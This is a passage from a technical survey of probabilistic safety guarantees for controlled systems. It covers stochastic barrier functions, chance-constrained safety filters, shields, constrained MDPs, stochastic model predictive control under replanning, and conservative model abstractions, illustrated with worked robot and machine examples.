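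Other variants relax the third condition or use more information about the noise. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) lets the expected value of B grow by a constant factor as well as a constant amount. Cosner and colleagues get tighter bounds when the gap between a barrier function's predicted and actual values is bounded at each step. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025), by Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, covers both bounded and unbounded regions under normally distributed disturbances.

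A barrier function B can also combine random and worst-case disturbances. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, describe a water tank with random monthly rainfall, where the operator knows only the range of demand. They treat demand as an opponent who moves after seeing the rain, and require that B not rise on average even under the opponent's best choices. If B is concave and the dynamics satisfy a convexity condition, it is enough to check this with the rainfall replaced by its mean. The resulting bound holds for any horizon, but it can be very loose. In one of their examples, the quantity that must stay below a limit can only fall and never reaches that limit, yet the bound on the violation probability is one third for the least favourable starting states.

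### Probabilistic barrier functions

Bounding an expectation ignores most of what a planner may know about the noise. Mestres and colleagues instead put a probability into the condition that a safety filter checks at each step. Their function h is non-negative exactly on the allowed region, and it is a probabilistic barrier function if every allowed state has an input u with

P( h(f(x, u, w)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

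This is the filter condition for bounded disturbances, with "for every w in W" replaced by "with probability at least 1 − δ". If it holds at each step, the next state is in the allowed region with at least that probability, and by the rule above, the system stays there for the whole trip with probability at least (1 − δ)^T.

Mestres and colleagues give four ways for the filter to check this condition without knowing the full distribution. Each uses the quantity D = h(f(x, u, w)) − (1 − γ) h(x), which must be non-negative. The first uses Markov's inequality and needs the mean of D and an upper limit b on it. If the mean is at least b(1 − δ), D is negative with probability at most δ. The second applies Cantelli's inequality and needs the mean and variance. The third replaces the mean with a sample average and uses Hoeffding's inequality to set a margin for sampling error. It requires D to be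 bounded and to split into terms that separate the input from the disturbance. The fourth, the scenario approach, looks for one input that works for all the samples. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but D has to be concave in the input. The two sample-based conditions hold only with a stated confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative.

They tested the conditions on a simulated four-legged robot walking 20 steps in a corridor like ours, with walls at ±0.5 m. The table shows the smallest noise standard deviation at which the filter could no longer find an input that passed.

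| Condition | Knowledge used in the test | Noise at which the filter failed | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Mean and upper limit | 0.03 m | 3.5 ms |
| Cantelli | Mean and variance | 0.16 m | 3.8 ms |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 samples | 0.13 m | 3.9 ms |
| Scenario | 113 samples | 0.21 m | 80 ms |

In 400 runs per setting, all four kept violations far below the theoretical limit, but that limit was easy to meet. With δ = 10%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, so up to 88% of the runs could have failed without contradicting the guarantee.

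Mestres and colleagues also tested the Hoeffding version on a Unitree Go2, a real four-legged robot, after recording 5,000 steps of disturbances on the test course. The course was 3 m long and 1 m wide, with a sideways slope covered in slippery plates. The robot stayed within the limits in four of five runs, while the unfiltered controller and a filter that assumed no disturbance consistently broke them. The filter clearly helped, but five runs are too few to confirm a probability, because a true success rate of 30% or 99% could produce the same result.

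*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, December 2025) extends the method to disturbances of any distribution. It builds h from flat pieces, one for each face of each obstacle. The condition for a face then depends on the disturbance in only one direction, so the filter can move that face by a quantile of the disturbance in that direction. Every distribution has quantiles, and the planner can compute them from a formula or estimate them from data. The filter divides δ among the obstacles and needs to keep the robot beyond only one face of each.

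Their corridor test used noise of 0.03 m and a base controller that deliberately steered towards a wall. With an allowed violation probability δ of 10% over 20 steps, the robot left the corridor in 3.7% of 5,000 runs under their filter. The rate was 0.02% under an earlier filter based on expectations and 1.3% to 2.8% under the method of Fushimi and colleagues. All these filters met the 10% limit, and a rate closer to it is better because it means the filter interfered less with the controller. Much of the gap between 3.7% and 10% comes from splitting δ equally between the walls, although the controller steered towards only one of them. With δ set to 1%, the expectation-based filter found no permitted input.

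When the filter estimated the quantiles from about 108,000 samples, it left the corridor in 3.8% of runs and took 1.3 ms per step on average. The scenario approach took 390 ms and never left the corridor in 500 runs. In a cluttered map with 13 obstacles, the new filter steered the robot through 150 steps at about 5 ms each. The guarantee assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a floor that gets more slippery during the trip.

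### When the robot doesn't know where it is

These filters use the exact state, but a real robot only has an estimate. A filter can keep the estimated position between the walls while the true one is outside. Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, bound the two ways this can go wrong separately. Let y be the estimated value of h and choose a threshold η > 0. A violation requires either that y falls to η or that the estimate is too high by at least η. If y may not fall on average from one step to the next, the violation probability over T steps is at most

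exp( −(y₀ − η)² / (2Tσ²) ) + (T + 1) exp( −η² / (2τ²) ).

Here σ measures how much y jumps unpredictably at each step, and τ measures the estimation error. Both have to be light-tailed, roughly like normal variables with those standard deviations. (The general theorem also allows σ and τ to change over time and y to shrink by a fixed factor per step.)

For a robot 0.5 m from a single wall, with σ = 0.03 m and τ = 0.02 m, the best threshold is about 0.09 m, and the bound is 1% over 20 steps. Over 100 steps, the bound rises to 40% because the unpredictable jumps add up.

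Lin and Egerstedt's filter also requires a larger margin whenever the predicted uncertainty is high. They compared it with an expectation-based filter and a probabilistic barrier function, both adapted to estimated states, in 500 simulated runs through a dense field of obstacles. Their filter and the expectation-based filter always reached the goal, but theirs avoided collisions in 99.0% of runs and the expectation-based filter in only 69.0%. The probabilistic barrier function avoided collisions in 95.8% of runs but reached the goal within the given time in just 12.6%. When the model was inaccurate, the collision-free rates fell to 95.6% for their filter, 62.2% for the expectation-based filter and 75.8% for the probabilistic barrier function.

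The proof drops the term that contains the extra margin, so the theorem gives the same probability bound with or without it. The evidence for the margin, which is the filter's distinguishing feature, comes from the simulations.

### The greatest probability of staying inside

All of these methods give a lower limit on the probability of safety under some policy. In 2008, Alessandro Abate and colleagues showed how to compute the greatest probability that any policy can achieve. When the disturbances at different steps are independent, one works backwards from the end of the horizon:

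V(x, T) = 1 for x in A

V(x, t) = max over u of E[ V(f(x, u, w), t+1) ] for x in A

V(x, t) = 0 for x outside A.

V(x, 0) is the greatest probability of staying in the allowed region for all T steps, starting from x. Dynamic programming computes it, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but averages over disturbances instead of taking the minimum.

The level set { x : V(x, 0) ≥ 1 − ε } contains exactly the states from which some policy meets the joint chance constraint. It is the probabilistic counterpart of a safe set, as replacing the expectation with the minimum over all w in W shows. V then takes only the values 0 and 1, and each backward step removes the states from which the disturbance can force an exit, as in Bertsekas's procedure. The states that keep the value 1 for every horizon length are the candidates for the worst-case safe set.

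If the corridor robot keeps its usual policy, its level sets can be computed without maximising over policies. Over 100 steps, the robot has at least a 99% chance of staying safe from anywhere in the corridor, even right at the wall. For a 99.5% chance, it must start within about 0.45 m of the centre line. No starting point gives a 99.9% chance.

A safe set keeps the system inside it, but an unlucky push can move the robot out of a level set without breaking any limit. Gao and colleagues avoid this by defining invariant sets, which require the system to stay in the set itself. To find one, they compute a level set, treat it as the new allowed region and repeat until it stops shrinking.

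One example is a room whose temperature should stay between 23 °C and 28 °C for 50 minutes, with limited heating and cooling and random heat from people, sunlight and appliances. The greatest possible probability of staying within the range is above 98% from every starting temperature in it, so the whole range qualifies at once. The temperature fell below the range in 1.5% of 1,000 simulated runs that began at 23 °C.

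With finitely many states and inputs, a linear program gives V exactly. If they are continuous, the planner has to use a grid, and Gao and colleagues' bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it doesn't help over an infinite horizon. For that case, they first compute a worst-case safe set, assuming bounded disturbances, and then add the states from which the system can enter that set in one step with high enough probability. In another example, a robot moves on a map of 16 cells and can stop permanently in one of them. From the states in the set they found, it avoids all obstacles forever with probability at least 90%, because it can reach that cell and stay there.

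Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier functions and grids both approximate this same recursion. A barrier function replaces the backward computation with two numbers, B(x₀) and c. This takes little computation, but the approximation may not approach the true probability, however much effort goes into finding the function. A grid's approximation does approach the true probability as the cells get smaller, but it requires much more computation. They also prove that the safest policy can choose its input from the current state and time alone, without memory or randomness. The policies in earlier examples needed memory or randomness because they also had to reduce costs.

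### Shields and constrained Markov decision processes

Computer scientists study the same problem with Markov decision processes, models in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. For systems with discrete actions, the counterpart of a safety filter is a shield, which monitors an agent that is learning or following its own goals and blocks actions that are too dangerous.

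A probabilistic shield evaluates an action by the probability of a violation if the agent takes it now and then acts as safely as possible. Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a version in 2020 that allows an action if this risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest risk available in that state. This leaves the agent some freedom even where every action is risky. But the agent may take the permitted extra risk at every step, so its risk over the whole run can be higher than the risk the shield calculated.

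Limiting the extra risk per step in absolute terms does bound the risk of the whole trip. Let R(x, t) = 1 − V(x, t) be the lowest achievable risk over the remaining steps, and let the shield allow an action only if the expected value of R after it is at most R(x, t) + c. R is non-negative and equals 1 after a violation, so it is a time-varying barrier function, and the total risk over T steps is at most R(x₀, 0) + cT. If the corridor robot can steer freely and c is 0.01%, the shield lets it aim for any point within about 0.13 m of the centre line, and the risk over 100 steps is at most 1.01%.

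In a constrained Markov decision process, the planner maximises expected reward while keeping an expected total cost below a limit d. If every step in violation costs 1, the total cost is the number of violations N. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number, because N is at least 1 on every trip that has any:

P( N ≥ 1 ) ≤ E[N] ≤ d.

So setting d = ε guarantees the joint chance constraint. If there are finitely many states and actions, the planner can find the best policy by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The policy may have to choose some actions at random.

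A limit on the expected number of violations is more conservative when violations come in clusters. The corridor robot is rarely past a wall for two steps in a row, so its expected number of violations is only about 1% higher than the probability of at least one. A car that slides into a ditch and stays there for 50 steps counts as 50 violations, so a limit of d = 1% would hold the probability of an accident to 0.02%. The planner can avoid this by counting only the first violation, which requires the yes-or-no variable that records whether one has occurred. The expected count then equals the probability of a violation.

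The inequality gives no useful bound when d is 1 or more. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used a limit of 25 per episode in their experiments with Safety Gym, a 2019 set of test environments for learning agents, so an agent could meet that limit and still have a violation in every episode. The inequality also doesn't apply to discounted costs, which learning algorithms often use. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start, so an agent can meet a 1% limit on the discounted cost even if it is certain to crash at that step.

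## Does the guarantee survive replanning?

Most planners compute a plan for some steps ahead, apply only its first input, measure the new state and plan again from there. This is model predictive control (MPC), and it lets a robot react to events it couldn't foresee at the start. It also changes what a chance constraint means, because the path the robot actually takes consists of the first steps of many different plans.

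Replanning can break the guarantee in two ways. One is that the planner may find no plan. Suppose the corridor robot can plan at most 0.1 m of steering per step and allows a 1% chance of hitting each wall at each step. The margin one step ahead is 0.23 m, so the plan must bring the robot within 0.27 m of the centre line. If a push leaves it 0.4 m from the line, full steering brings it only to 0.3 m, and no plan meets the requirement. The robot has broken no limit, but the planner has no input to apply. If the planned position was 0.27 m from the line, an outward push of one standard deviation or more is enough to cause this, and that happens one time in six. A planner is recursively feasible if having a solution now ensures that it will also have one at the next step.

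The other danger is that each plan gets a fresh risk allowance. If each of 100 plans may carry a 1% risk, Boole's inequality only limits the total risk to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Suppose the robot steers freely and saves time by driving close to the right-hand wall. Each plan puts the next position 0.27 m from the centre line, where the risk of hitting that wall is 1%. Every plan meets its constraint, but the chance of a safe trip is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

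Control engineers therefore distinguish two kinds of chance constraint. An open-loop constraint applies to the predictions for a single plan, starting from the latest measured state. A closed-loop constraint applies to the real system, including replanning, with probabilities assessed from the start of the trip.

### Ending each plan in a safe set

Worst-case planners have a standard way to stay feasible. Each plan must end in a safe set, and its margins grow with each step to allow for every disturbance in W. When the planner replans, it can reuse the old plan by dropping the step the robot has just carried out, shifting the rest to start from the new measurement, and adding one step of the policy that holds the system in the safe set. The new measurement differs from the prediction by one disturbance from W, which the old margins already covered, so the shifted plan satisfies every limit.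 The optimiser may find a better plan, but it always has at least this feasible one.

The argument fails for margins based on probability. The robot's margin is 0.23 m one step ahead and 0.26 m two steps ahead, so when a planned position moves from two steps ahead to one, its limit loosens by 0.03 m. A push of 0.25 m shifts that position by 0.125 m even after the robot corrects for half of it, which is more than the limit loosens. With unbounded noise, no finite margin is enough. Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), in *Probabilistically Input-to-State Stable Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, conclude that strict recursive feasibility is then impossible for the standard scheme, which starts every plan at the measured state.

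Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, divide the repairs into two families. The first still starts each plan from the measured state but adds worst-case margins, which requires bounded noise. The second changes the state from which the plan starts. In their analysis, the key difference is which past state the probability of violation refers to.

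Their example of the worst-case family treats only one disturbance as random. The margin i steps ahead is

βᵢ = γ₁ + a₁ + … + aᵢ₋₁,

where γ₁ is the probabilistic margin for a single step and aⱼ is the largest effect that a disturbance can have j steps later. If the robot's pushes follow a normal distribution cut off at 0.25 m, γ₁ is 0.21 m and the other terms add up to 0.25 m, for a total of 0.46 m. A purely worst-case margin would be 0.5 m, and a purely probabilistic one about 0.25 m.

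This extra caution gives the planner a strong guarantee. The bound on the next step's risk holds from whatever state the robot has actually reached, so multiplying the per-step probabilities of safety bounds the risk of the whole trip. But the method can require much more caution in systems where a disturbance takes several steps to affect the constrained quantity. A gust, for example, changes a drone's acceleration first and its position only later. In such systems γ₁ is close to zero, and the margins are essentially worst-case ones, however much risk the user allows.

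### Planning from the predicted state

Hewing and Zeilinger start each plan from the measured state if that gives a solution, and otherwise from the state that the previous plan predicted for this moment. The rest of the old plan can always be followed from that predicted state, because the prediction contains no noise. Meanwhile, a fixed correction steers the real system back towards the planned path.

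Replanning complicates the guarantee because it resets the gap between the real and planned states to zero at times that depend on the noise, whereas the planner computed its margins for a gap that evolves freely. Hewing and Zeilinger can still prove a closed-loop bound if the margins come from symmetric sets and the noise is unimodal (roughly, its density falls off from the centre in every direction). Under these conditions, resetting the gap to zero never makes it less likely to stay within the set.

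Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, proposed a simpler repair, which is never to reset the gap. Each plan starts from the state that the previous plan predicted. The measured state affects only the cost that the planner minimises, hence the name "indirect feedback", and all the tightened limits apply to the planned state. The gap then evolves in the same way whatever plans the optimiser chooses, so the planner can compute all its margins before the trip begins, as it could for a single plan. This gives recursive feasibility under unbounded noise and bounds the closed-loop probability of violation at each time. The noise may be correlated over time, as long as its mean and covariance are known. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) still uses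 the same starting point as a fallback when the measured state gives no solution.

A bound on the risk as seen from the start may not hold partway through a particular trip. Suppose the planned path runs 0.2 m from the centre line and a push has taken the robot to 0.45 m. The correction halves the gap, so the robot's expected position after the next step is 0.325 m from the centre line, with a 4% chance of hitting the wall. The constraints don't account for this risk because they don't depend on the measured position. The cost function may pull the plan towards the centre, but no constraint requires it.

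Köhler and colleagues combined the two approaches in a multi-step scheme, which resets the planned state to the measured one every M steps. The margins are probabilistic for the first M steps and grow by worst-case amounts after that. The scheme is essentially the worst-case scheme above when M = 1, and it is indirect feedback when M is infinite. They compared all three on a system with four state variables and bounded noise, in 1,000 simulated runs of 300 steps. The controller had to hold a position close to a limit in one task, with 30% violations allowed, and get as close to the limit as possible in the other, with 10% allowed.

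| Scheme | Holding a position: relative cost | Violations | Approaching the limit: average distance | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 1.00 | 27.1% | 0.0171 | 9.5% |
| Multi-step (M = 35, then M = 2) | 1.09 | 5.8% | 0.0041 | 0.008% |
| One random step, rest worst-case | 1.20 | 0.0% | 0.0006 | 0.005% |

In the holding task, indirect feedback used most of the permitted risk and matched the cost of an optimal linear controller. In the other task it did worst, staying further from the limit yet breaking it far more often. Indirect feedback has to leave room for all the error that may have built up since the start, even if little has. Planning from the measured state accounts for the actual error, so it needs to leave room only for future disturbances.

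### One risk budget for the whole mission

Indirect feedback bounds the risk at each time separately. Wang and Gros address the joint constraint, which covers the whole mission. They use the probability that the system will stay within its limits until the end of the mission, given its current state. Under a fixed policy, this probability can fall after bad luck, but at every time its average over all possible missions, counting failed ones as zero, equals the probability at the start.

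So after bad luck, the planner doesn't have to restore the original 99%, which may be impossible. It only has to avoid making things much worse than the old policy would. At step k, Wang and Gros accept a new policy if

P(safe until T under the new policy) ≥ γₖ · P(safe until T under the old policy),

where both probabilities start from the current state and γₖ is at most 1. If the first policy was safe with probability S₀, the whole mission is safe with probability at least γ₁ γ₂ ⋯ γ_{T−1} S₀. The old policy always passes the test, so the planner always has a solution, even with unbounded noise.

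Suppose the corridor robot is right at the wall halfway through its 100 steps. Its usual policy would finish safely with probability 99.3%, so with γₖ = 1 a new policy must do at least as well. If the robot is on the centre line instead, a new policy must match 99.93%, so the planner can't take more risk just because the robot is in a safer position. The only slack is the difference between the 99.85% probability of finishing safely at the start and the required 99%. Spread over 99 replans, this allows each new policy's probability of finishing safely to be about 0.009% lower, in relative terms, than that of the policy it replaces.

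The rule needs the old policy's remaining probability at every step, which is hard to compute in general. Wang and Gros estimate it for linear systems from sampled disturbances. Their plans must also extend to the end of the mission, so the first plans are long.

### Backup policies

In Wang and Gros's rule, the old policy serves as a backup. A planner can also use a backup designed for the purpose, such as braking to a stop at the roadside. If disturbances are bounded and the backup is certain to reach a safe set without breaking a limit on the way, the system stays safe indefinitely, even if the planner never finds another plan. Before applying each input, the planner only has to check that the backup will still work afterwards.

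With unbounded noise, the backup has some probability of failing. The shielding rule that limits extra risk per step still applies, but it uses the backup's probability of failure instead of the lowest achievable risk. Switching to the backup does not increase this probability, so at least one input is always permitted.

A backup that only stabilizes the system gives a weaker guarantee. Pfefferkorn and Findeisen study a planner that applies zero input whenever it has no solution, on a system that is stable without control. They prove that over any finite period the state stays, with high probability, within a distance of its resting point that depends on the starting state and the size of the noise. Some states within that distance may lie outside the allowed region, so the result doesn't bound the probability of leaving that region.

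Another option is to loosen the limits when no plan satisfies them. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) requires the loosening to be as small as possible and to have certain probabilistic properties. In simulations, the method solved problems that planners without feedback from the measured state could not. But a plan that needed looser limits satisfies only those limits, and the method doesn't yet cover constraints on a whole mission.

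### Nonlinear systems and limited actuators

Indirect feedback depends on a gap that evolves in the same way whatever the plan. In a nonlinear system, the plan affects how the gap evolves. For example, friction may damp errors well at low speed but hardly at all at high speed.

Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, get around this for systems that contract. If two copies of such a system start in different states and receive the same inputs without noise, they move closer together. Let one copy be the real system and the other a noise-free prediction, and let V be a suitable squared distance between them. With noise,

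E[V(t+1)] ≤ ρ E[V(t)] + c, with ρ < 1,

so E[V] never exceeds c/(1 − ρ) if the two copies start together. By Markov's inequality, V is at most c/((1 − ρ)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ at each time. This holds for any rule that chooses inputs from past information, including a planner that keeps changing its mind. The planner can therefore tighten the limits by a fixed amount and start each plan from the noise-free prediction. It is then recursively feasible and meets the closed-loop chance constraint at each time, for any independent zero-mean noise with a known bound on its covariance.

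The margins have to cover a very wide range of cases. Köhler and Zeilinger simulated three masses connected by springs and dampers, with noise that was almost always zero and occasionally very large. They allowed a 5% probability of violation, but the highest violation rate at any time was 0.17% over 100,000 noise sequences. Planners that relied on a worst-case noise bound had no solution for this problem.

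A system that doesn't contract by itself needs a correction that pulls it towards the planned path. Large errors need large corrections, and with unbounded noise these will sometimes exceed what the motor can deliver. *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) includes the motor's limit in the error model. The correction each motor delivers always lies between zero and the full amount. If a squared measure of the error shrinks in both extreme cases, it also shrinks in between. This gives sets like those of Köhler and Zeilinger, and the inputs never exceed their limits.

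Each plan starts from a point between the measured and the predicted state:

z = (1 − ξ) · measured + ξ · predicted, with ξ between 0 and 1.

Setting ξ = 1 always gives a solution, but the objective penalizes a large ξ, so the plan tends to start near the measured state. A smaller ξ shrinks the gap between the plan's start and the measured state and can't raise the gap's expected square, so the method doesn't need unimodal noise.

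Like their earlier sets for limited steering, the method doesn't cover the corridor robot, whose errors don't die out without control. Its margins are also wide. Even if the robot could steer freely, a 1% risk per step would require a margin of 1.15 m.

Karam and colleagues narrow their sets by using the fact that errors shrink faster when they are small enough to leave the motor within its limits. Their proof of this refinement wrongly assumes that the mean squared error among large errors is no greater than the overall mean, and the resulting bound fails for noise with rare but very large pushes. The wider sets don't depend on this assumption.

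### A robot among pedestrians

Planners that share a space with people often use only an open-loop constraint and a fallback. *Scenario-based motion planning with bounded probability of collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2025) presents one such planner, Safe Horizon MPC. It bounds the probability that a plan leads to a collision with any pedestrian at any of its 20 steps (four seconds in total). Earlier real-time planners bounded the risk separately for each step, and often for each pedestrian too.

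The planner draws 1,351 possible futures, each with a path for every pedestrian, and looks for a plan that avoids collisions in all of them. If at most ten of these futures affect the plan, its collision probability is at most 5%, with 99% confidence. If more than ten do, or if no such plan exists, the robot slows down.

de Groot and colleagues simulated 100 runs with eight pedestrians and normally distributed motion. One baseline avoided only the pedestrians' average paths. Another applied the exact formula for a normal distribution to each pedestrian at each step, and a third used samples to bound the risk at each step. They then estimated each plan's true collision probability from 100,000 further samples.

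| Planner and limit | Highest collision probability of any plan | Average time to finish | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paths only | 99.9% | 10.1 s | 13 ms |
| Normal formula, 5% per step and pedestrian | 22.6% | 10.3 s | 10 ms |
| Normal formula, 0.031% per step and pedestrian | 0.19% | 18.4 s | 11 ms |
| Samples, 0.25% per step | 0.02% | 19.2 s | 83 ms |
| Safe Horizon MPC, 5% per plan | 0.92% | 16.0 s | 27 ms |

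The last three planners all guarantee a collision probability of at most 5% per plan. Safe Horizon MPC finished fastest of the three, though it was still about five times safer than required. The sampling planner with a looser limit of 5% per step finished slightly sooner, in 15.6 s, and its riskiest plan had a collision probability of 0.49%, but it offers no guarantee for the whole plan. When pedestrians could suddenly turn to cross, the normal formula had to handle many possible paths and took 106 ms on average with its strictest limit, while Safe Horizon MPC still took 27 ms. Safe Horizon MPC's slowest computation in either test took 67 ms, longer than the 50 ms between plans.

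The planner that used only average paths had 102 collisions in the 100 runs, and the others had none. Safe Horizon MPC did better than its guarantee implies. At 20 plans per second, a 16-second run involves about 320 plans, each with its own 5% risk allowance, so the guarantee doesn't limit the risk over the whole run. The robot probably did well because the pedestrians' positions are most uncertain at the end of a plan, and it replans many times before it gets there. A hundred runs without a collision are also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3% per run.

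In simulation, the planners knew the exact distribution of the pedestrians' motion. On a real wheeled robot with up to three pedestrians, de Groot and colleagues assumed that people keep a roughly constant velocity, and saw no collisions even when people turned or sped up. On 30 occasions with three pedestrians, more samples shaped the plan than the guarantee allowed, and the robot slowed down. This worked in the tests, but slowing down isn't a backup policy that has been proven safe, since a pedestrian can walk into a stopped robot.

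## What makes an approximate model of the world conservative?

The planner for the robot among pedestrians assumed that people keep a roughly constant velocity, which is wrong whenever someone stops. All planners simplify the world in some way. A safety guarantee still holds despite the simplification if the model's only error is to allow behavior that can't happen in reality.

### Every real transition needs a counterpart

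A model usually has coarser states than the real system. For the corridor robot, the model might record only which 15 cm cell the robot is in. Let α(x) be the model state that represents the real state x, and suppose for now that the policy is fixed. The model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the real system can move from x to x′, the model can move from α(x) to α(x′).

Let S be a set of model states that the model never leaves, and suppose that every real state represented in S lies in the allowed region. If the real system starts in a state represented in S, it stays in the allowed region forever. To prove this, suppose that α(x(t)) is in S. The real system moves to x(t+1), so the model can move from α(x(t)) to α(x(t+1)). Since the model has no transition out of S, α(x(t+1)) is also in S, and the same argument applies at the next step.

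Coarse cells make the safe set larger than necessary. With pushes of up to 0.1 m, the robot's error never exceeds 0.2 m. In a model with 0.15 m cells that start at the centre line, the smallest set of whole cells that the error cannot leave extends to 0.3 m.

The proof works for "never leaves" because that is a claim about all behaviours, and the model includes every real behaviour. It does not work for "can reach", which is a claim that some behaviour exists, because the behaviour found in the model may be one that the real system lacks. Suppose there is a charging socket on the corridor wall. In a model with pushes of up to 0.3 m, the robot can drift to the socket, but if the real pushes are at most 0.1 m, it never will. Proving that a real system can reach a state requires the opposite kind of model, in which every transition has a real counterpart. "Will reach, whatever happens" is a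 claim about all behaviours, so a sound model can prove it. If every trajectory in the model arrives at the socket within 20 steps, so does every real one.

More conditions apply when a planner uses the model to choose inputs. Any input the planner may choose in a model state must be available in every real state that the model state represents, and the model must include every real result of that input. The controller must also be able to tell which model state it is in. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) names two formal versions of these conditions. In a feedback refinement relation, the real system uses the same input as the model. In an alternating simulation relation, it may use a different input, as long as every real result has a counterpart in the model.

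### Sets, intervals and combinations of the two

A set-valued model, such as the one defined by the disturbance set W, lists the states that may come next without giving their probabilities. The planner can use it to find a safe set by deleting states as before, but not to calculate how likely the system is to leave any other set.

A robust Markov model gives a set of probability distributions over the next state. It is conservative if the real distribution always belongs to this set. In the simplest version, an interval model, each transition has a lowest and a highest probability. Other versions allow every distribution within some distance of an estimate, measured for example by the Wasserstein distance. Intervals arise when a model state covers many real ones. For example, the corridor robot's chance of hitting the wall at the next step ranges from 0.13% to 0.62% in the cell between 0.4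 m and 0.5 m from the centre line, depending on its exact position.

In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to plan with such models by dynamic programming. Let rₖ(x) be the worst-case probability of failing within k steps from a working state x, under the best policy. Then

rₖ₊₁(x) = min over u of max over p in P(x, u) of Σ p(x′) rₖ(x′),

where P(x, u) is the set of distributions that the model allows, and r equals 1 for failed states. An opponent picks the worst distribution at each step.

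As an example, take a machine that is normal, degraded or failed, with no inputs to choose. From "normal" it degrades with probability 0.05 to 0.10, and otherwise it stays normal. From "degraded" it fails with probability 0.01 to 0.03, and otherwise it returns to normal. Working backwards from the end gives

- within one step: 0 from normal, 0.03 from degraded
- within two steps from normal: 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003
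- within three steps from normal: 0.10 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.003 = 0.0057.

The worst-case probability of failure within three steps is therefore 0.57%. A planner who used the midpoints of the intervals, 0.075 and 0.02, would get 0.29%, about half as much. In this example, the opponent always picks the upper end of each interval. With more than two possible next states, it gives each state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the most dangerous states.

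If we read the same model as set-valued, no state is safe. The first round of deletion removes "degraded" because it can lead to failure, and the second removes "normal" because it can lead to "degraded". This result is correct, since the machine will eventually fail, but it doesn't show that failure takes 367 steps on average even in the worst case. A set of states is safe under an interval model only if the highest probability of leaving it is exactly zero.

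The recursion can overstate the risk because it lets the opponent choose probabilities separately in each state. Suppose the machine degrades with probability 10% and fails with probability 1% on hot days, and with probabilities 5% and 3% on cold days. The risk of failure over three steps on the same day is then at most 0.29%. The interval model gives 0.57% because it combines the hot-day chance of degrading with the cold-day chance of failing.

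Stochastic difference inclusions combine sets and probabilities, as in the water tank example with random rainfall and worst-case demand. The variable v is random with a known distribution, and an opponent picks the next state from the set G(x, v). A planner can use these models to bound the probability of violating a constraint, but can find a worst-case safe set only by treating v as a worst-case disturbance too.

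Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan point out that this form also covers distributions with unknown parameters. Suppose the robot's pushes have a standard deviation of 0.1 m and a mean somewhere between −0.05 m and 0.05 m. We can write each push as μ + 0.1v, where v is standard normal, and let the opponent pick μ. But the opponent picks after seeing v, so it can shift every push outwards. The probability of a push larger than 0.3 m is at most 0.64% for any fixed mean, and 1.24% against this opponent. The opponent can also change μ at every step, which makes the model more cautious. If the real mean never changes, the planner can avoid this added caution by including μ in the state.

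### When the model leaves something out

A model may be conservative nearly always but occasionally wrong. Suppose that at each step, whatever happened before, the next state follows the model with probability at least 1 − κ and can be anything otherwise. With a set-valued model, the system then stays in the safe set for T steps with probability at least (1 − κ)^T, which is the (1 − δ)^T rule with κ in place of δ. If a probabilistic model bounds the risk over T steps by ε, the real risk is at most ε + Tκ. For the machine, κ = 0.1% raises the three-step bound from 0.57% to 0.87%. Over 1,000 steps, Tκ reaches 1, so the bound no longer limits the risk.

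The condition "whatever happened before" is hard to meet, because a model that is wrong in 0.1% of test cases may be wrong every time in one particular state. A planner may then choose actions that lead to that state because the model makes it look attractive.

A model can fail to be conservative because it leaves out a variable. Suppose the machine wears out, so that the "degraded" state leads to failure in 1% to 3% of cases when the machine is new and almost always when it is old. Records from new machines fit the 1% to 3% interval. To cover old machines as well, the upper end has to rise to 100%, which raises the three-step bound on the probability of failure to 19%, even for a new machine. The wider interval is valid but nearly useless. A model that includes wear in its state can keep the upper end at 3% for new machines.

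If the limit itself concerns the missing variable, no interval helps at all. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system that has two state variables. In a simple version of their example,

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = a x₂ with a > 0,

and the system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is non-negative. The model keeps only x₁, and it predicts x₁ exactly. Take two runs with x₁ = 0 and no input. If x₂ starts at zero, h stays at 1 for ever. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows exponentially and h falls without limit. The model state and the inputs are identical in both runs, so no safety filter or monitor that uses only these can tell them apart.

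Some missing variables do less harm. If x₂ died out by itself, or if its effect on h levelled off, a finite safety margin would be enough. If x₂ influenced x₁, an observer could infer it from the motion of x₁. For the cases where a margin suffices, Mootz and colleagues prove that

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

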